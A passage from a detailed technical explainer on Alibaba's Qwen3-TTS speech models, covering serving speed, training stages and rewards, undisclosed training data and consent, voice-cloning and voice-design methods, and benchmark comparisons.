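| 16 | 29.7 ms | 21.8 ms | 72.6 ms | 37.2 ms |
| 64 | 121.3 ms | 29.1 ms | 552.8 ms | 220.9 ms |

The cloning figures apply only when the server has already processed the reference recordings. On a freshly started server, the first sound takes about 131 milliseconds in either setup, and the delay is presumably the same whenever a user supplies a new voice.

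Part of the lead over Alibaba's 97 milliseconds probably comes from sending less audio in the first packet. With a built-in voice on two GPUs, the real-time factor is 0.085, or about 7 milliseconds per frame. Four frames would take longer than the 21.5 milliseconds in the table, so the first packet must be shorter than Alibaba's four frames.

Very small packets give the decoder too little context to join the pieces smoothly, and large ones delay the first sound, according to a June post by vLLM (2026) about its work on speech models. vLLM therefore sends a small first packet followed by larger ones, and gives the decoder 25 earlier frames as context each time. The post also reports slower results on two Nvidia H20s, where cloning took 71 milliseconds to produce the first sound for one request and 1,128 milliseconds for 64.

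### Speed on a single machine

Most people who download the models run them on one graphics card for one listener. The PyPI page gives measurements for that case, with the 1.7B model cloning a voice. In the table, "Before" means without the package's main optimisation. The page's real-time factor is the inverse of the one used here, so the table shows converted values.

| Hardware | Real-time factor, before | After | First sound, before | After |
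|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 1.22 | 0.24 | 850 ms | 174 ms |
| RTX 4060 (cheaper gaming card) | 4.35 | 0.55 | 2,905 ms | 460 ms |
| H100 (data-centre GPU) | 2.28 | 0.30 | 1,525 ms | 241 ms |
| DGX Spark (desktop computer) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 661 ms | 400 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin (robotics computer) | 5.46 | 0.92 | 3,573 ms | 693 ms |

Without the optimisation, the RTX 4090 needs about 12 seconds for ten seconds of speech and the RTX 4060 about 43. Even an H100 can't keep up with playback. (Because the official code doesn't stream, the "before" times to first sound come from modified versions that do.)

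Each frame requires about 500 small operations on the GPU. In the standard code, Python starts them one by one, so the GPU spends most of its time waiting. The package records the whole sequence once as a CUDA graph, which the GPU can replay as a single operation. With a single listener, the 4090 is faster than the far more expensive H100 because it has a higher clock speed and the H100's capacity for parallel work goes unused. The smaller model only shortens the wait for the first sound on the 4090 from 174 milliseconds to 156.

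vLLM ran into the same problem on its servers. With 64 cloning requests at once, the GPU running the language model was busy only about 14% of the time and the one running the decoder 6%. Batching the preparatory work and removing other overheads raised output from 27 to 43 seconds of audio per second. Speed had a cost in the MTP module, where small rounding differences built up over dozens of steps until they could affect the sound, so the engineers kept parts of it at higher numerical precision.

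The first-sound times in the table are for packets of eight frames, or 640 milliseconds of speech. Smaller packets would start sooner but require more decoding work. On the Jetson, the optimised 0.6B model starts after 240 milliseconds with one-frame packets but then falls behind playback, with a real-time factor of 1.33. With two-frame packets, it starts after 266 milliseconds and just keeps up, with a factor of 0.96.

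### Serving many listeners

A low average real-time factor doesn't guarantee smooth playback on a busy server, because one late packet is enough to cause a gap. Kamahori, Kadekodi and colleagues (2026), in *VoxServe*, state the condition for every packet after the first:

time since the first packet arrived ≤ total length of the packets already delivered

Early packets build up a reserve of audio. The first packet is always urgent, and VoxServe gives urgent packets the whole GPU. Most later packets can wait, so VoxServe processes them in batches on a small part of the GPU.

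The researchers counted a request as successful if sound began within 200 milliseconds and never stalled. They based the 200-millisecond target partly on studies of how quickly people take turns in conversation. On one H100, VoxServe handled 48 requests per second with at least 90% of them successful. The best competing system, SGLang-Omni, reached 32, and vLLM-Omni never exceeded about 6 successful requests per second.

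The last figure is hard to reconcile with vLLM-Omni's results. With 64 requests in progress on two H200s, vLLM-Omni produced 235 seconds of audio per second in a built-in voice. The median time to first sound was 121 milliseconds. The tests used different GPUs, packet sizes and request patterns, and each team tested its own software, so operators would have to measure capacity on their own traffic.

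vLLM's set-up guide, *Qwen3 TTS 12Hz 1.7B CustomVoice*, lists only one Nvidia GPU as the basic hardware requirement. A server loads one model at a time, so an operator has to restart it with a different model to switch from built-in voices to cloning. For Alibaba's own package, Qwen recommends the FlashAttention 2 add-on, which saves GPU memory but works only on compatible cards.

Speech that doesn't have to start immediately can be generated without a GPU. OCDevel (2026), a developer's site, reports making podcast-length audio with quantized versions of the model on rented CPUs, at a cost of about $5 to $7 a month. It describes the quality as comparable to GPU output.

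## What was it trained on, and how?

Alibaba trained Qwen3-TTS in six stages. Three pre-training stages used millions of hours of recordings to teach the model to read text aloud. Three post-training stages then adjusted how it speaks, using people's preferences, automatic scoring and recordings of particular speakers. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* covers all six in less than a page and leaves out most of the details another team would need to repeat them.

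### Pre-training

The first stage used more than five million hours of speech, which would take about 570 years to play:

5,000,000 hours ÷ 24 ÷ 365.25 ≈ 570 years

With the 12Hz tokenizer, that comes to 225 billion frames, or 3.6 trillion speech tokens. The amount is large but no longer unusual. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that is about half the size of the larger Qwen3-TTS model and was trained on 6.1 million hours. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of more than 20 million hours for a later Alibaba model that answers questions in speech.

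A collection this large inevitably contains bad transcripts. If a transcript leaves out a sentence that the speaker says, the model learns that speech can contain words missing from the text, and it may later add words of its own. *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025), which describes an earlier Alibaba model, attributes such invented content to wrong labels and mispronunciations in the training data. In the second stage, Alibaba therefore sorted the data by quality and continued training on the better part. Hu and colleagues report that this reduced invented content and made the speech much better, but they give no figures and don't explain how they sorted the data or how many hours were left.

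*MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a competing open model, shows what this kind of sorting can involve. Its developers started from podcasts, audiobooks, broadcasts, films and other online recordings. Software cut these into stretches with one speaker, transcribed them, and discarded a clip if, for example:

- the transcript repeated a phrase more than six times in a row, a sign that the recogniser had failed;
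- a network that estimates sound quality gave it 2.8 or less;
- the language of the audio didn't match that of the transcript;
- the number of characters per second was implausible for the language.

The last check would catch many transcripts with a missing sentence, because the audio would be too long for the text.

In the third stage, Alibaba raised the maximum length of a training example from 8,192 to 32,768 tokens and used more long recordings. If a "token" here means one time step of the main network, the limits for the 12Hz models are:

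8,192 ÷ 12.5 = 655 seconds, or about 11 minutes

32,768 ÷ 12.5 = 2,621 seconds, or about 44 minutes

The limit almost certainly counts each frame once, because counting its 16 tokens separately would allow less than three minutes of speech, and Alibaba reports generating more than ten minutes at a time. The 44 minutes is a maximum, since instructions, any reference recording, and any text the model reads before it starts speaking also count toward the limit. The longest texts in Alibaba's long-reading test have 2,000 words, or about 13 minutes at 150 words per minute, so the test covers less than a third of that maximum.

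### Preference pairs

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate all its recordings, including dull ones. To steer the model towards speech that people like, Alibaba began post-training with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text models. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of outputs, one better than the other, whereas earlier methods first trained a separate network to predict people's ratings.

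Alibaba built its pairs from human feedback on speech in several languages. Hu and colleagues don't say what people judged, but as a guess, a pair could be two readings of "The train leaves at nine," one with natural stress and the other flat or with the last word mumbled.

Training minimises the following quantity:

loss = −average of log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

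- x is the input: the text, plus a reference voice or an instruction if there is one.
- y⁺ is the preferred clip and y⁻ the rejected one, each as a sequence of speech tokens.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to clip y, given x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability according to a frozen copy of the model from before this stage.
- β is a positive number chosen in advance. A higher value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
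- σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- The average runs over all pairs, and log is the natural logarithm.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy give each clip the same probability, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training moves the preferred clip's logarithm to 4 and the rejected clip's to −6, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31. The preferred clip is then 55 times as probable as it was at the start. Ten seconds of speech contain 2,000 tokens, so for a clip of that length the average increase per token is 0.2%.

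Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could ruin a model's output.

### Rule-based rewards

The second post-training stage uses Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a form of reinforcement learning from the Qwen team itself. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, introduced it for text models. The model generates several outputs for the same input, software scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more probable. It maximises this objective:

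objective = average over inputs of (1 ÷ G) × Σ min( sᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(sᵢ) × Aᵢ )

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

sᵢ = ( π(yᵢ|x) ÷ π_old(yᵢ|x) )^(1 ÷ |yᵢ|)

- G is the number of clips generated for input x, yᵢ is one of them, and Σ adds up the results for all G.
- rᵢ is the clip's reward, between 0 and 1.
- Aᵢ, the advantage, is how far the clip's reward lies above or below the group's average.
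- π is the model in training, and π_old is the version that generated the clips.
- |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in the clip, so sᵢ is the average change in probability per token.
- clip(sᵢ) is sᵢ kept within narrow limits around 1. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004 for text.

Alibaba calls its rewards "rule-based" but doesn't give the rules. A simple one would be 1 minus the word error rate. Four readings of the five-word sentence about the train might then score as follows:

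| Clip | Recogniser's errors | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | None | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 3 | One word | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | Three words | 0.4 | −1.63 |

Training makes the first two clips more probable and the fourth less probable. The limits on sᵢ prevent one batch from changing the model too much. With a limit of 1.0004, a clip of 2,000 tokens can become a little more than twice as probable before further increases stop counting. If all the clips in a group earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Clark and colleagues, using a related method, started with 5,089 training sentences and kept only 2,348 groups after dropping those with nearly equal rewards.

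That related method, GRPO, calculates a separate probability ratio for each token. Zheng and colleagues argue that this adds noise, which builds up over long outputs and can permanently damage the model. The argument should apply to speech, which has long token sequences, but they tested it on a 30-billion-parameter text model. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that GSPO learned about equally well without the sᵢ weights, as long as it still ignored whole responses whose probability had changed too much. Xiang and colleagues went back to GRPO for Alibaba's hosted speech model in July. The choice of rewards therefore probably matters more than the choice between the two methods.

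Other developers have published their rewards, which gives some idea of what Alibaba's could be:

- In *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026), the reward for speech comes from a recogniser's transcription errors.
- Clark and colleagues give word accuracy a weight of 90% and speaker similarity 10%, with a penalty for clips more than 35% longer than the original recording.
- Xiang and colleagues reward correct content, plausible length, variety and well-timed pauses. A later stage adds speaker similarity and sound quality.

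### Why use both people and rules?

Software can check words and voice similarity, but it is much worse at judging whether speech sounds natural. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of training on a Korean call-centre voice. Prosody is the rhythm, stress and melody of speech. In the table, the character error rate is like WER but counts characters instead of words, and the Elo score is a ranking based on listeners' choices between pairs of clips.

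| Version | Character error rate | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 2.90% | 1,150 |
| GRPO, rewarding accuracy and likely tokens | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO, with speaker similarity added | 42.63% | 879 |
| DPO, first round | 5.80% | 1,097 |
| DPO, second round | 3.60% | 1,190 |
| DPO, third round | 3.30% | 1,064 |

The first reward made the words more accurate but the speech monotonous, and listeners ranked the resulting model last of the nine systems they heard. With the similarity reward, the model often failed to stop at the end of a sentence. DPO avoided both problems with only 200 human-labelled pairs per round. But its benefit is less certain than Shin and colleagues suggest. Only the model from the second round beat the starting model, by 40 points, and the ranking is based on 596 votes.

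Alibaba ran DPO before GSPO, which is the riskier order. If GSPO's rules measured only word errors, it could have made the speech flatter after DPO had improved it. Hu and colleagues write that the 1.7B model sounds natural "without overfitting to ASR-related metrics" (ASR is automatic speech recognition), but they don't compare the model before and after GSPO.

For the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni, Alibaba ranked preference pairs automatically, by word error rate and by mistakes in pausing at punctuation. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes multilingual pairs, but still no separate stage with rule-based rewards for speech. Qwen3-TTS has that stage, and its pairs come from people, so Alibaba may have moved the two automatic scores from the pairs to the GSPO rules.

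### Particular speakers

In the last stage, Alibaba lightly fine-tuned the model on particular speakers, which presumably produced the nine built-in voices. For Aiden, the American voice, Alibaba used recordings in only one language, but the model can speak all ten languages in that voice.

Users can also fine-tune the Base models. *Fine Tuning Qwen3-TTS-12Hz-1.7B/0.6B-Base*, a model card on Hugging Face, offers samples in Emirati Arabic, which isn't one of Qwen3-TTS's ten languages.

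The downloadable Base models have very probably gone through DPO and GSPO, though not speaker fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the 1.7B model's best English result to post-training, and their table lists that result under "Base". The name is slightly misleading, because a "base" text model has usually had only pre-training.

### What Alibaba hasn't disclosed

| Subject | What Alibaba states | What is missing |
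|---|---|---|
| Recordings | More than five million hours | Sources, licences, whether the speakers consented |
| Languages | Ten | Hours per language |
| Quality sorting | A "dedicated pipeline" | Criteria, hours kept |
| DPO | Pairs based on human feedback | Number of pairs, who judged them and on what, value of β |
| GSPO | Rule-based rewards | The rules, their weights, group size |
| Speaker fine-tuning | One voice trained on one language | Whose voices they are, amount of audio |
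| Computing | Nothing | Hardware, training time, number of passes through the data |

The first row matters most for a voice-cloning model, since a voice can identify a person. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate speech synthesis responsibly, notes that consent and licensing are often unclear for voices collected from the internet. It calls on developers to disclose their sources, licences, consent conditions and collection methods, none of which Alibaba discloses.

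Other developers also say little about where their training data came from. Clark and colleagues mention only "public and private corpora", and the MOSS-TTS developers name types of recording. *Alania-2* (2026), which describes a Turkish system, is more specific. The real speech used to train the system comes from a public collection of YouTube videos under Creative Commons licences, and its built-in voices belong to no real person. Even so, the licences don't show that every speaker consented, because someone can upload a video under such a licence without asking everyone who speaks in it.

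Hu and colleagues also report no ablations of the training stages. An ablation repeats the training with one part left out, to measure what that part contributes. Without ablations, nobody outside Alibaba can tell how much of the models' accuracy comes from the five million hours, the quality sorting, DPO or GSPO.

Alibaba has released no Qwen3-TTS model from before DPO or GSPO, so outsiders can't directly measure what those stages changed. The closest substitute is Clark and colleagues' comparison of their own model before and after DPO and GRPO together. When it cloned voices from speaker embeddings, the average word error rate fell from 8.00% to 6.71%, and on everyday recordings from 7.52% to 4.81%. Those gains may be somewhat inflated, because for most languages the same recogniser scored both the training clips and the final test. Comparing Qwen3-TTS's Base and CustomVoice models does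 give a rough idea of what speaker fine-tuning changed.

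## How does it copy, invent and direct a voice?

The voice Qwen3-TTS produces depends on what comes before the first frame of speech in its input. This can be a list of numbers, a recording or a written description.

### Cloning from a speaker embedding

The simpler way to clone a voice uses a small network called the speaker encoder to reduce the recording to a speaker embedding. The embedding has 2,048 numbers in the 1.7B model and 1,024 in the 0.6B model. Only the Base models contain the encoder, according to *ECAPA-TDNN Voice Encoder (from Qwen3-TTS 1.7B)*, the page of a project that offers it as a separate download.

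The encoder's design, ECAPA-TDNN, comes from speaker verification, where software decides whether two recordings are of the same person. Mastrapasqua, in *Extending Qwen3-TTS*, a developer's account of rewriting the software in the programming language C, describes how it works:

1. The software converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram with 128 frequency bands and about 94 time steps per second.
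2. Several layers of filters turn each time step into 1,536 numbers, which also reflect the sound up to several hundred milliseconds around it.
3. For each of the 1,536 numbers, the network computes a weighted average and a weighted standard deviation over the whole recording.
4. A final layer turns the resulting 3,072 numbers into the embedding.

The third step makes recordings of any length comparable. For each of the 1,536 numbers, it computes:

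μ = Σ wₜ × hₜ

σ = √( Σ wₜ × hₜ² − μ² )

Here hₜ is the number's value at time step t, and wₜ is the weight of that time step. The weights add up to 1, and during training the network learns which time steps to weight most heavily. A long vowel, for example, reveals more about the speaker's vocal tract than a silence does.

Neither sum depends on the order of the time steps, so the embedding can represent the sound of a voice and some short-range habits, but not how the speaker paces a sentence or where the pitch rises and falls within it.

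It also seems to represent more than the voice. Alibaba trained the encoder together with the main network, which rewarded the encoder for keeping anything that helps to predict a recording, including the room and the microphone. Ronacher ran a small test that suggests the same. He cut a podcast episode into two-second windows and tried to find the ones where he was speaking by comparing each window's embedding with one of his own voice.

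| Encoder | Reference recording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | His conference talk | Didn't work at all |
| Qwen3-TTS | 20 seconds of the same podcast episode | 98% of the rest correct |
| ECAPA model trained for speaker verification | His conference talk | Found him in 97% of windows |

The speaker was the same in both references, so the recording conditions very probably explain the failure. This evidence comes from one person's voice in one episode, but Mastrapasqua similarly warns that the encoder picks up background music, room noise and other speakers. A clean recording is therefore a better starting point for this kind of cloning.

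### Cloning from a recording and its transcript

The other route is in-context cloning, the default in Alibaba's package. The user supplies the recording and its transcript. The tokenizer converts the recording into speech tokens, which the model treats as the beginning of its own output. Its text input is the transcript followed by the new text. The model then predicts the next frame as usual. In training, the voice in a recording rarely changed halfway through, so the most probable continuation is more speech in the same voice.

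The transcript identifies which words the recording already covers. Without it, the model would have several seconds of speech with no matching text, and no way to determine where the new text should begin.

This route also seems to use the speaker embedding. According to Qwen's README, which Ecosyste.ms copied, a setting that makes the software use "only the speaker embedding" may reduce the quality of the clone. This wording implies that the default uses both the embedding and the tokens.

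| | Embedding alone | Recording with transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | A recording | A recording and its transcript |
| What the model receives | One vector | Apparently that vector, plus 200 speech tokens per second of recording, plus the transcript |
| What it can carry over | The sound of the voice, some of the recording conditions | Also rhythm, melody, accent and mood |
| Main advantage | Short input, no transcript needed | Closer match to how the person speaks |

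The design mostly explains the third row. The speech tokens are in their original order, so they can give the model the speaker's stress and pacing within a sentence. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* likewise recommends the embedding for real-time cloning and the recording with its transcript for better prosody.

Carrying over more isn't always an advantage. Someone who clones an English speaker to produce French may not want the English accent, and a cloning guide by OCDevel (2026) lists avoiding it as an advantage of using the embedding alone. The guide also reports that the input before speech begins takes 10 tokens with the embedding and more than 80 with the recording. (The second figure must depend on the recording's length, since each second adds 12.5 frames.) Outside tests of which route clones better have given more complicated results than Alibaba's advice suggests.

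The package can process a recording once and reuse either kind of reference for any number of texts. The embedding alone takes about 4 kilobytes.

### What does "three seconds" promise?

Qwen advertises a "3-second rapid voice clone". This probably means that three seconds of recording is enough to get a recognisable voice, not that it gives the best one.

At 150 words per minute, three seconds of speech contain seven or eight words, which the tokenizer turns into about 37 frames. Many of the language's sounds won't occur in so few words, and the model won't have an example of how the person asks a question, laughs or gets angry. It has to fill these gaps with what it learned from other speakers in training. The result may be a plausible, similar voice that differs from the real person's in ways a friend would notice.

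Hu and colleagues don't report how a clone's similarity changes with the length of the recording, so their results can't show how much similarity users lose by stopping at three seconds. Qwen's own cloning example uses a longer recording, with a 22-word transcript that would take about nine seconds to say at the same speaking rate.

Other users choose even longer recordings, with Ronacher using 28 seconds of his conference talk and Mastrapasqua settling on 30 seconds as the default. Mastrapasqua reports that extra length helps less and less, and that variety matters more than duration. This fits how the encoder works, since a second half-minute of the same monotone would hardly change the averages. Google also asks for 30 seconds in Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, a hosted competitor, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*.

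A short or imperfect recording can still be good enough for some purposes. Ronacher's talk was far from a studio recording, but he got what he calls a "halfway convincing" version of himself.

### Inventing a voice from a description

For voice design, the software arranges the sequence in ChatML, the format that Qwen's chatbots use to separate the turns of a conversation. The user's description of the voice goes first, where the user's message would be. The text to read goes where the chatbot's answer would be, and the speech tokens follow it.

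Ronacher, for example, asked for a man in his forties with a "warm, natural, medium-low voice" and an easy conversational pace. A description can also cover only the delivery. One of Qwen's examples describes an incredulous tone in which panic slowly becomes audible, without specifying the speaker's age or sex.

The backbone started as a text model, so it could already interpret such descriptions to some extent before it processed speech. Training then linked the descriptions to sounds. Hu and colleagues attribute the system's "robust text comprehension capabilities" to the text model.

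The Qwen3-TTS Technical Report also mentions a "thinking pattern" that the developers switched on at random during training to improve how the model follows instructions, especially complicated ones. The report doesn't explain what the pattern is. In the Qwen3 text models, thinking means writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. If the speech models do something similar, VoiceDesign might turn "a nervous job applicant" into a list of properties, such as a raised pitch and frequent pauses, before speaking. Using the pattern in only some training examples would teach the model to work with or without it.

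In their conclusion, Hu and colleagues link the thinking pattern to their voice design results. They give no results for a model without it, so the size of its contribution is unknown. The README doesn't mention it, and users have no documented way to turn it on or off.

### How InstructTTSEval works

Alibaba tested VoiceDesign and CustomVoice on InstructTTSEval, a benchmark that Huang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *InstructTTSEval*, built from films, television dramas and variety shows. They selected 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese clips of highly expressive speech. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts audio, described each clip in terms of 12 features, such as pitch, speed, age, accent and emotion. Each clip then became three tasks:

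- **Acoustic-Parameter Specification (APS)** gives the model the full list of features, for example a high female pitch that rises sharply and a pace that quickens with panic.
- **Descriptive-Style Directive (DSD)** turns the list into ordinary prose and leaves some features out at random. GPT-4o did the rewriting.
- **Role-Play (RP)** gives only a character or situation, such as someone on the phone to the emergency services after an accident. The model has to work out how that person would sound.

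A speech model reads the words of the original clip aloud, following the instruction. Gemini marks the result true if its main features fit the instruction, or false if at least one important feature clearly conflicts with it. The score is the percentage of results marked true.

Hu and colleagues use the right abbreviations but expand them wrongly, giving DSD as "Description–Speech Consistency" and RP as "Response Precision". The second is seriously misleading because a reader would not guess that RP refers to role-play.

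Huang and colleagues compared Gemini's judgements with those of three people on 50 clips for each task and language. Half the clips were paired with an instruction from a different clip, so guessing would have been right about half the time. Gemini's judgements matched the majority's on 87% of APS clips, 79% of DSD clips and 71% of RP clips.

The original recordings, used as another check, don't score 100% either. On the English clips, they scored 96.2% for APS, 89.4% for DSD and only 67.2% for role-play (RP). The language model that wrote the role-play instructions never received the audio, so some instructions don't fit the actor's performance very well.

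### How well do the models follow instructions?

The table combines the scores in the technical report with those of the original recordings. The second group of models creates a voice from the instruction, while the third uses a fixed set of voices.

| System | English APS | DSD | RP | Chinese APS | DSD | RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 96.2 | 89.4 | 67.2 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 69.8 |
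| **Creates a voice** | | | | | | |
| Qwen VoiceDesign | 82.9 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 65.1 |
| MiMo-Audio (open) | 80.6 | 77.6 | 59.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 | 61.5 |
| Hume (commercial) | 83.0 | 75.3 | 54.3 | – | – | – |
| VoiceSculptor (open) | – | – | – | 75.7 | 64.7 | 61.5 |
| VoxInstruct (open) | 54.9 | 57.0 | 39.3 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 42.6 |
| Parler-TTS mini (open) | 63.4 | 48.7 | 28.6 | – | – | – |
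| **Uses fixed voices** | | | | | | |
| Qwen CustomVoice, 12Hz | 77.3 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 83.0 | 77.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 76.4 | 74.3 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3 | 93.8 | 80.1 | 88.2 | 90.9 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.6 | 86.0 | 67.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 75.5 |

VoiceDesign is clearly the best of the open models. It is level with Hume on APS and beats it by 7 points on DSD and 14 on RP. Its lead over Hume is therefore largest where the instruction is vague and the model has to interpret it, as one would expect of a system built from a language model.

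CustomVoice leads OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts by 28 points on APS in Chinese, but by only 0.9 points on APS and 2.8 on DSD in English. With 1,000 clips per score, the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Hu and colleagues write that CustomVoice is significantly better "across all metrics", but cite only the Chinese result as an example.

Gemini leads both groups by a wide margin, though the benchmark may be biased in its favour. Gemini models both described the clips and judged the results, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models tend to favour their own output. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13 points more than the original actors on English role-play, probably because it produces the clear, slightly exaggerated emotion that the judge rates highly, rather than because it performs the scenes better.

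The comparison has two other weaknesses. Alibaba copied the scores of Gemini, GPT-4o-mini-tts and several others from the 2025 paper and doesn't say which version of Gemini judged the Qwen3-TTS models. If it wasn't the version used in that paper, the scores aren't strictly comparable. Hu and colleagues also write that CustomVoice does well at "preserving speaker identity" while following instructions, but InstructTTSEval measures only whether the speech fits the instruction. A model could even gain points by departing from its fixed voice, for example when the instruction asks for a child.

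CustomVoice scores lower than VoiceDesign in every column, probably because many instructions specify an age, sex or type of voice, and it has only nine built-in voices, none of them a child's. For GPT-4o-mini-tts and the Gemini models, Huang and colleagues picked a voice at random from those of the right sex. Alibaba doesn't say how it picked among CustomVoice's nine voices.

The unreleased 25Hz CustomVoice model scored higher than the public one in English, 82.8 to 77.1 on DSD and 69.3 to 63.7 on RP. The two were about equal in Chinese.

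### Where it fails to follow instructions

A more recent benchmark gives a more detailed picture. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MINT-Bench*, tested VoiceDesign in all ten of its languages, with about 1,000 instructions each in English and Chinese and about 300 in each of the others. They aren't entirely independent of Alibaba, since three of them, including the corresponding author, are also listed as contributors to Qwen3-TTS. The score is:

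score = p × average of (s + b)

- s is Gemini's mark for how well the clip follows the instruction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (strong).
- b is a bonus of up to 2 points, one for natural and one for expressive speech. Only clips with an s of 3 can earn it.
- p is the share of clips with a word error rate below a threshold for that language.

The highest possible score is 5. The last column covers English instructions to change the delivery partway through, such as from quiet and thoughtful to loud, fast and angry.

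| System | Ten languages | English | Chinese | Changes partway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.75 | 3.66 | 2.95 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.63 | 3.45 | 2.93 | 3.80 |
| ElevenLabs | 3.22 | 3.12 | 2.61 | 2.50 |
| Qwen VoiceDesign | 3.19 | 2.94 | 3.12 | 1.99 |
| MiniMax | 2.70 | 2.62 | 2.62 | 1.99 |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 1.99 | 2.15 | 1.82 | 2.24 |
| Ming-omni-tts (best other open model overall) | 1.25 | 1.79 | 2.68 | 1.92 |

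VoiceDesign comes first in Chinese, ahead of every commercial system, and almost matches ElevenLabs across all ten languages. Part of the Chinese lead may come from accurate pronunciation rather than better acting, because p lowers the score of any system that often gets words wrong. In Chinese, VoiceDesign's word error rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

VoiceDesign does badly when the delivery has to change over time, as in Qwen's example of gradually rising panic. It scores only 1.99 in English on this kind of instruction, compared with 3.44 when the instruction combines two fixed properties. It also does badly when asked to stumble over words (1.20) or to produce a specified sound such as a cough (2.03).

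Gemini wrote the instructions and judged the speech in this test too, so its lead again deserves some caution. But in English, Chen and colleagues report that Gemini agreed with the human consensus nearly as much as people agreed with each other (74.8 versus 77.3).

Both benchmarks used Gemini 2.5, which Google has since replaced. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* that the version released in September 2026 can also create voices from descriptions and clone a person's voice after a consent check. The gap between VoiceDesign and the best commercial systems may therefore have grown.

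### Keeping a designed voice

VoiceDesign can produce a noticeably different speaker each time, even if the description stays the same. MINT-Bench measures this by generating several clips from one instruction and computing the speaker similarity between those that follow it well:

diversity = (1 − average similarity) × share of clips that follow the instruction well

VoiceDesign scores 0.37 in English. Since the share can't exceed 1, the average similarity between two successful clips is at most 1 − 0.37 = 0.63. This variation is useful for choosing among several voices, but not for an audiobook in which a character has to sound the same in every chapter.

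Qwen's README therefore recommends designing a voice once and then cloning it:

1. VoiceDesign produces a short clip that fits the description.
2. The Base model processes the clip and its text as it would a recording of a real person.
3. The Base model reads every further line in that voice.

The user already has an exact transcript of the clip, because the clip was generated from it. In Qwen's example, the speaker in the clip is a nervous 17-year-old who has found someone's calculus notebook, and the later lines continue the conversation.

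However, the user can no longer direct the voice with instructions, because it now comes from a Base model. They can still write emotion into the text, or make the reference clip in the mood that most of the lines need, since in-context cloning carries some of the mood over. Making one clip per mood is harder, because VoiceDesign might give each clip a different speaker.

### Blending two voices

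Ronacher found that embeddings allow more than the documentation suggests. For instance, averaging two of them gives a voice somewhere in between. He combined his own voice, a, with the designed man in his forties, b:

blend = (1 − t) × a + t × b

The result is his own voice when t is 0 and the designed one when t is 1. He then adjusted the length of the vector, because the average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than either. If a is (5, 0) and b is (0, 5), their average is (2.5, 2.5), which has a length of 3.5 instead of 5. Multiplying it by 1.41 gives (3.5, 3.5), which has the right length and points halfway between a and b.

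He made eleven blends of the same sentence. The voice stopped sounding like him quite quickly, though it kept some of his features. Blending worked better when the two recordings had similar sound quality, and his own was a little hollow because he had worn a lapel microphone. This fits the earlier sign that the embedding includes the recording conditions, so averaging mixes those too.

To keep a blend, he generated a new recording with it and used that as the reference from then on, which changed the voice slightly.

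### Directing a cloned voice

In his other experiment, Ronacher tried to make a cloned voice follow instructions, which officially only the unreleased VoiceEditing model can do. He computed an embedding of his voice with the Base model and gave it to CustomVoice in place of one of the nine built-in voices, along with a written instruction.

This is possible because both models represent a speaker as a single vector inserted at the same point in the input sequence. In CustomVoice, the vector comes from a stored table with one row for each built-in voice. In Base, it comes from the speaker encoder. Both vectors have 2,048 numbers, and the rest of the network receives no information about where they came from. The networks are also almost the same, since Alibaba made CustomVoice by lightly fine-tuning the base model. Mastrapasqua compared their weights layer by layer and found a cosine similarity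 of about 0.9999. CustomVoice therefore processes the new vector much as Base would, and it can also follow instructions.

Users can also move the built-in voices from CustomVoice to the Base model and use them as if they had cloned them. *Qwen3-TTS preset voice embeddings*, a collection on Hugging Face, contains the nine rows they need from CustomVoice's table in a 37-kilobyte file.

It is less certain how well a cloned voice follows instructions. Mastrapasqua reports that with the embedding alone, the voice drifts and instructions don't work. Tiny differences between the weights of Base and CustomVoice add up as each frame influences the next. Mastrapasqua's solution is a much larger voice file (785 megabytes for the 0.6B model) that stores the differences for every layer along with the embedding. With this file, CustomVoice produces exactly the same audio as Base. According to Mastrapasqua,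 the 1.7B model also follows instructions to sound sad or happy.

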